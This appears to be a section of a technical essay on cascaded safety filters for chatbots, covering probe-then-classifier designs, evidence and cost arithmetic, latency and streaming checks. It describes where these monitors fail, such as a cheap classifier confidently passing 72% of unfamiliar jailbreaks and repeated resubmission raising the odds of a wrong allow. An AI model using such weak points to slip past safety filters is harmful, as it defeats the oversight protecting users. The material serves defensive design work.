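A cascade sends every item through a cheap classifier and passes only the doubtful ones to a more expensive one. The classifiers in Kramár and colleagues' cascade are a probe and a language model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. That model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. With a probe score s and two thresholds t₀ and t₁, the rule is:

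- allow the item if s ≤ t₀
- flag it if s ≥ t₁
- otherwise ask the language model, and follow its answer

This is a sequential test in which the second observation comes from a better instrument. The first score changes the odds of harm, and the program stops if the odds are already extreme. If the errors of the two classifiers are independent once we know whether the item is harmful, the evidence multiplies as it does in Wald's test:

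odds of harm = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the score × likelihood ratio of the second verdict

The same loss calculation can be used to decide when to switch to a different guard. Suppose the 20/80 guard has returned one "unsafe" verdict on a message from ordinary traffic, and a wrong allow costs $100. Allowing the message now has an expected loss of 39.9 cents. One more verdict from the same guard would reduce that loss by 12 cents, while one from a different guard that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would reduce it by 33 cents. The second guard is therefore the better choice if it costs less than about 21 cents more per call.

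For longer tests, Li and colleagues compare models by their price and waiting time per unit of evidence, with evidence measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The 20/80 guard provides 0.83 units per call and the 95% guard provides 2.65, so the 95% guard is worth up to 3.2 times the price of the 20/80 guard. A model with slower calls can still reach a decision sooner if it needs few enough of them.

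These figures still overstate the benefit of resampling, because they assume that each new verdict from the first guard adds independent evidence about harm. Suppose one "unsafe" verdict from the guard with the 3% error floor sends the item to a second guard, which wrongly flags 5% of benign items, independently of the first. The first guard sends 7.55% of benign items to the second, and the filter blocks 0.38% of all benign items. However, the second guard never checks harmful items that the first labels safe.

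### Anthropic's two-stage filter

The most detailed account of a cascade built for production is Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from Anthropic. Its filter looks for attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while the chatbot writes. If the score passes a threshold, the program calls an external classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

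z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The z values are scores on a log-odds scale, so adding them resembles adding log-likelihood ratios in Wald's test. The sum still includes the first stage's evidence after the second stage runs, whereas Google's cascade discards the probe's score once it has called the language model.

The probe can let an exchange continue but can't block one without the external classifier. This suits rare harms because a classifier that uses little compute can easily confirm that a message is probably benign but seldom provides enough evidence to block it. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

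The filter ran on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month in a shadow deployment. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the filter flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of the escalated traffic passed the second stage.

| System | Computing, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
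|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and response together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving relative to the system in the second row. The saving relative to the previous generation is about 29-fold, which fits the figures in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, where the filter used to add 23.7% to compute costs and now adds about 1%.

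Simple arithmetic explains most of the last step. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and a share e of traffic goes on to the second, the cost per item is

c₁ + e · c₂

In the cascade of two external classifiers, the first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second classifier's cost, and the first stage accounted for more than three quarters of it. Using a nearly free probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic as the first stage reduces the total to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction, as the paper reports. With a first stage that costs so little, the total depends almost entirely on the share of traffic it escalates.

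Much of the fall in refusals probably came from different thresholds and training, not from the cascade. Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system. But the version of the previous design that Cunningham and colleagues tested had a rate of only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system.

The security results are encouraging but rest on small counts. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and five in 569,000 attempts on the older cascade, which had no probe. At the older cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield fewer than two, so the final system may be no more secure. A separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks gives better evidence for combining a probe with a classifier. The pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone, or than two external classifiers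 did together. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the external classifiers' scores than the external classifiers' scores were with each other.

### Deciding which items to escalate

Google's cascade also had a lower weighted error than either of its components when it called the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 8% of items, although the error bars overlap widely. The probe alone had an error of 2.6%, and Flash alone had an error of 2.0%. A cascade could do better than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. Calling Flash on more items eventually increased the error, because the probe was more reliable than Flash on items with extreme scores. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed probes now running in Gemini, but they don't say that the full cascade is in use.

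When the first guard is uncertain, calling the second helps only if the second is likely to correct an error. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a small router network to predict, from the internal state of Llama Guard 3 1B, which items that guard gets wrong and the larger 8B version gets right.

On one benchmark, the small guard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67, and the large one had 0.71. A perfect router, one that knew the correct labels, would score 0.81 while calling the large guard on only 5.1% of items. It could beat the large guard because the small guard was right on some items that the large one got wrong.

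The trained router fell well short of that ideal. Across six benchmarks, its average F1 at identifying which items to escalate was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for a rule that escalated whenever the small guard was uncertain. Lee and colleagues point out that a small guard's uncertainty contains no information about whether the larger guard would classify the item correctly. When the larger model was Llama Guard 3 8B, the system was about as accurate as running that model on every item, and faster.

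Escalation also fails when an early stage is confidently wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The filter applies text-matching rules, then a lightweight classifier based on word frequencies, then a small neural network. The word-frequency classifier settled 80% of familiar traffic with little loss of accuracy. However, it confidently labeled as benign 72% of attacks from five sources missing from its training data, so those attacks never reached the neural network.

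This classifier's value of h is far too low, so another call appears to have no benefit in the loss calculation. Adjusting the threshold may not help much when attacks get the same scores as harmless messages. An operator can still detect the problem by sending the second stage a small random sample of the messages that the classifier confidently allowed and counting the disagreements.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast first-tier classifier to decide whether content is about biology, and sends only that content to a more expensive second tier. This selects messages by how much damage wrongly allowing them could do, whereas Anthropic's probe selects them by signs of an attack. A topic filter should be harder to fool with a harmless-sounding pretext, but it also sends ordinary biology homework to the second tier.

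### How long a verdict takes

Published figures for the delay caused by reasoning vary widely. In 2025, Sreedhar and colleagues found that full reasoning increased a guard's average time per item by 171%, while reasoning limited to one sentence increased it by 35%. In 2026, Na found a 150-fold difference in latency between a guard that reasons and ResponseGuard, which outputs only a label.

| Guard | How the researchers measured it | Time |
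|---|---|---|
| Sreedhar and colleagues, no reasoning | average per item, batched on eight GPUs | 0.019 s |
| Same model family, one sentence of reasoning | same | 0.026 s |
| Same model family, full reasoning | same | 0.051 s |
| Na, ResponseGuard, label only | one verdict on one GPU | 0.068 s |
| Na, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, reasoning | one verdict on one GPU | 10.1 s |
| Cai and colleagues, five passes in parallel | whole check | about 8.8 s |
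| Cai and colleagues, five passes in series | whole check, calculated | about 44 s |

The two sets of figures mostly measure different things, the average time per item and the time for a single verdict. A server that processes many items together can have a low average while each user still waits for a whole reasoning chain. The average determines the operator's computing bill, and the time for a single verdict determines the user's delay. Na's ten seconds is also slow for a chain of about 238 tokens, so a faster server would narrow the gap between the figures.

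Reasoning is justified only if it improves verdicts, and Na found little sign that it does on standard tests. In a separate experiment, Na trained the same small Llama model with and without reasoning, and both versions had an F1 score of 81.4 out of 100. LeanGuard, a label-only guard with about a third as many parameters, scored 82.9 while using roughly a hundredth of a reasoning guard's compute. When thresholds allowed 1% false alarms, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard.

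Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning helped when the guard had to apply a policy it had not seen in training. Their guard can answer with or without reasoning, so an operator can turn reasoning on only when the policy is unfamiliar. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a newer design that keeps the reasoning in the model's internal states and writes it out only when someone asks for an explanation.

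Ten seconds is enough for about 150 passes of ResponseGuard, a label-only guard, but repeated passes on the same item would add nothing. The operator could instead run several different guards, or abstain on items that score near the threshold. When ResponseGuard abstained on the half of items it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

Cai and colleagues built a guard that samples one model repeatedly to check whether a proposal's description matches its code. Each pass costs 1.6 cents, and the final system takes the majority verdict from five passes, for 8 cents per proposal. Three passes would be just as accurate and cost 4.8 cents, but the team kept five for a small margin of stability. A rule that stopped once three verdicts agreed would make the same decisions with fewer calls, but it would need several rounds, each taking 8.8 seconds.

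That is a research system for checking proposals while a vote is open, not a filter for live chat. Neither Anthropic nor Google mentions sampling one guard repeatedly when describing its filter. Cunningham and colleagues use several model calls to grade the answers that testers extract, but they do this offline, where nobody is waiting.

### Before, during and after the answer

A filter that checks a prompt before the chatbot starts to answer adds its whole running time to the user's wait. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) puts the typical limit for such checks at 50 milliseconds, and its own two-stage cascade averaged 41.6 milliseconds on a live server. The 50-millisecond limit leaves no time for a second stage that generates reasoning, and even ResponseGuard's single pass would be too slow on the hardware Na used. An operator with this limit can run several small classifiers at once, but a sequential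 test, which makes one call after another, is practical only for the few items where a longer wait is acceptable.

Checking during streaming gives the filter more time, because the user is reading while the chatbot writes. ResponseGuard rereads the answer after each sentence and stops it if the probability of harm passes a threshold. In Na's test it interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically after 7% of the text, and withheld 88% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers.

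That rate is so high partly because every sentence is another chance for a false alarm. If errors on different sentences were independent, a false alarm rate of 3.3% per sentence would interrupt 28.5% of ten-sentence answers. Because of these repeated looks, the operator has to set the threshold for the whole answer instead of for one sentence. Anthropic's probe produces a score at every token, which means many more looks per answer. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over neighboring tokens so that a single high value does not stop an answer. They also train the probe to give most weight to the tokens where it is most confident of harm, which heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

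Streaming also lets the program hold back the next sentence while a slower classifier checks an exchange that the first stage flagged as suspicious. With an escalation rate like Anthropic's 5.5%, few users would notice the pause.

After the answer has gone out, delay does almost no harm, so the operator can run the full sequential test. At Cai and colleagues' price of 1.6 cents per pass, the lead-of-four rule would cost about 11 cents per audited message. Auditing a random 1% of messages would therefore cost about a tenth of a cent per message of total traffic. An audit comes too late to prevent a wrong allow, but it can lead to action against an account, and people can label the audited messages for the next calibration set. A blocked user who appeals can also wait a little longer, so an appeal is a good time to use a different, more expensive guard.

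If people can resubmit content and get an independent verdict each time, the chance that a filter wrongly allows it at least once grows with each attempt, so the filter should carry its evidence over from one submission to the next.
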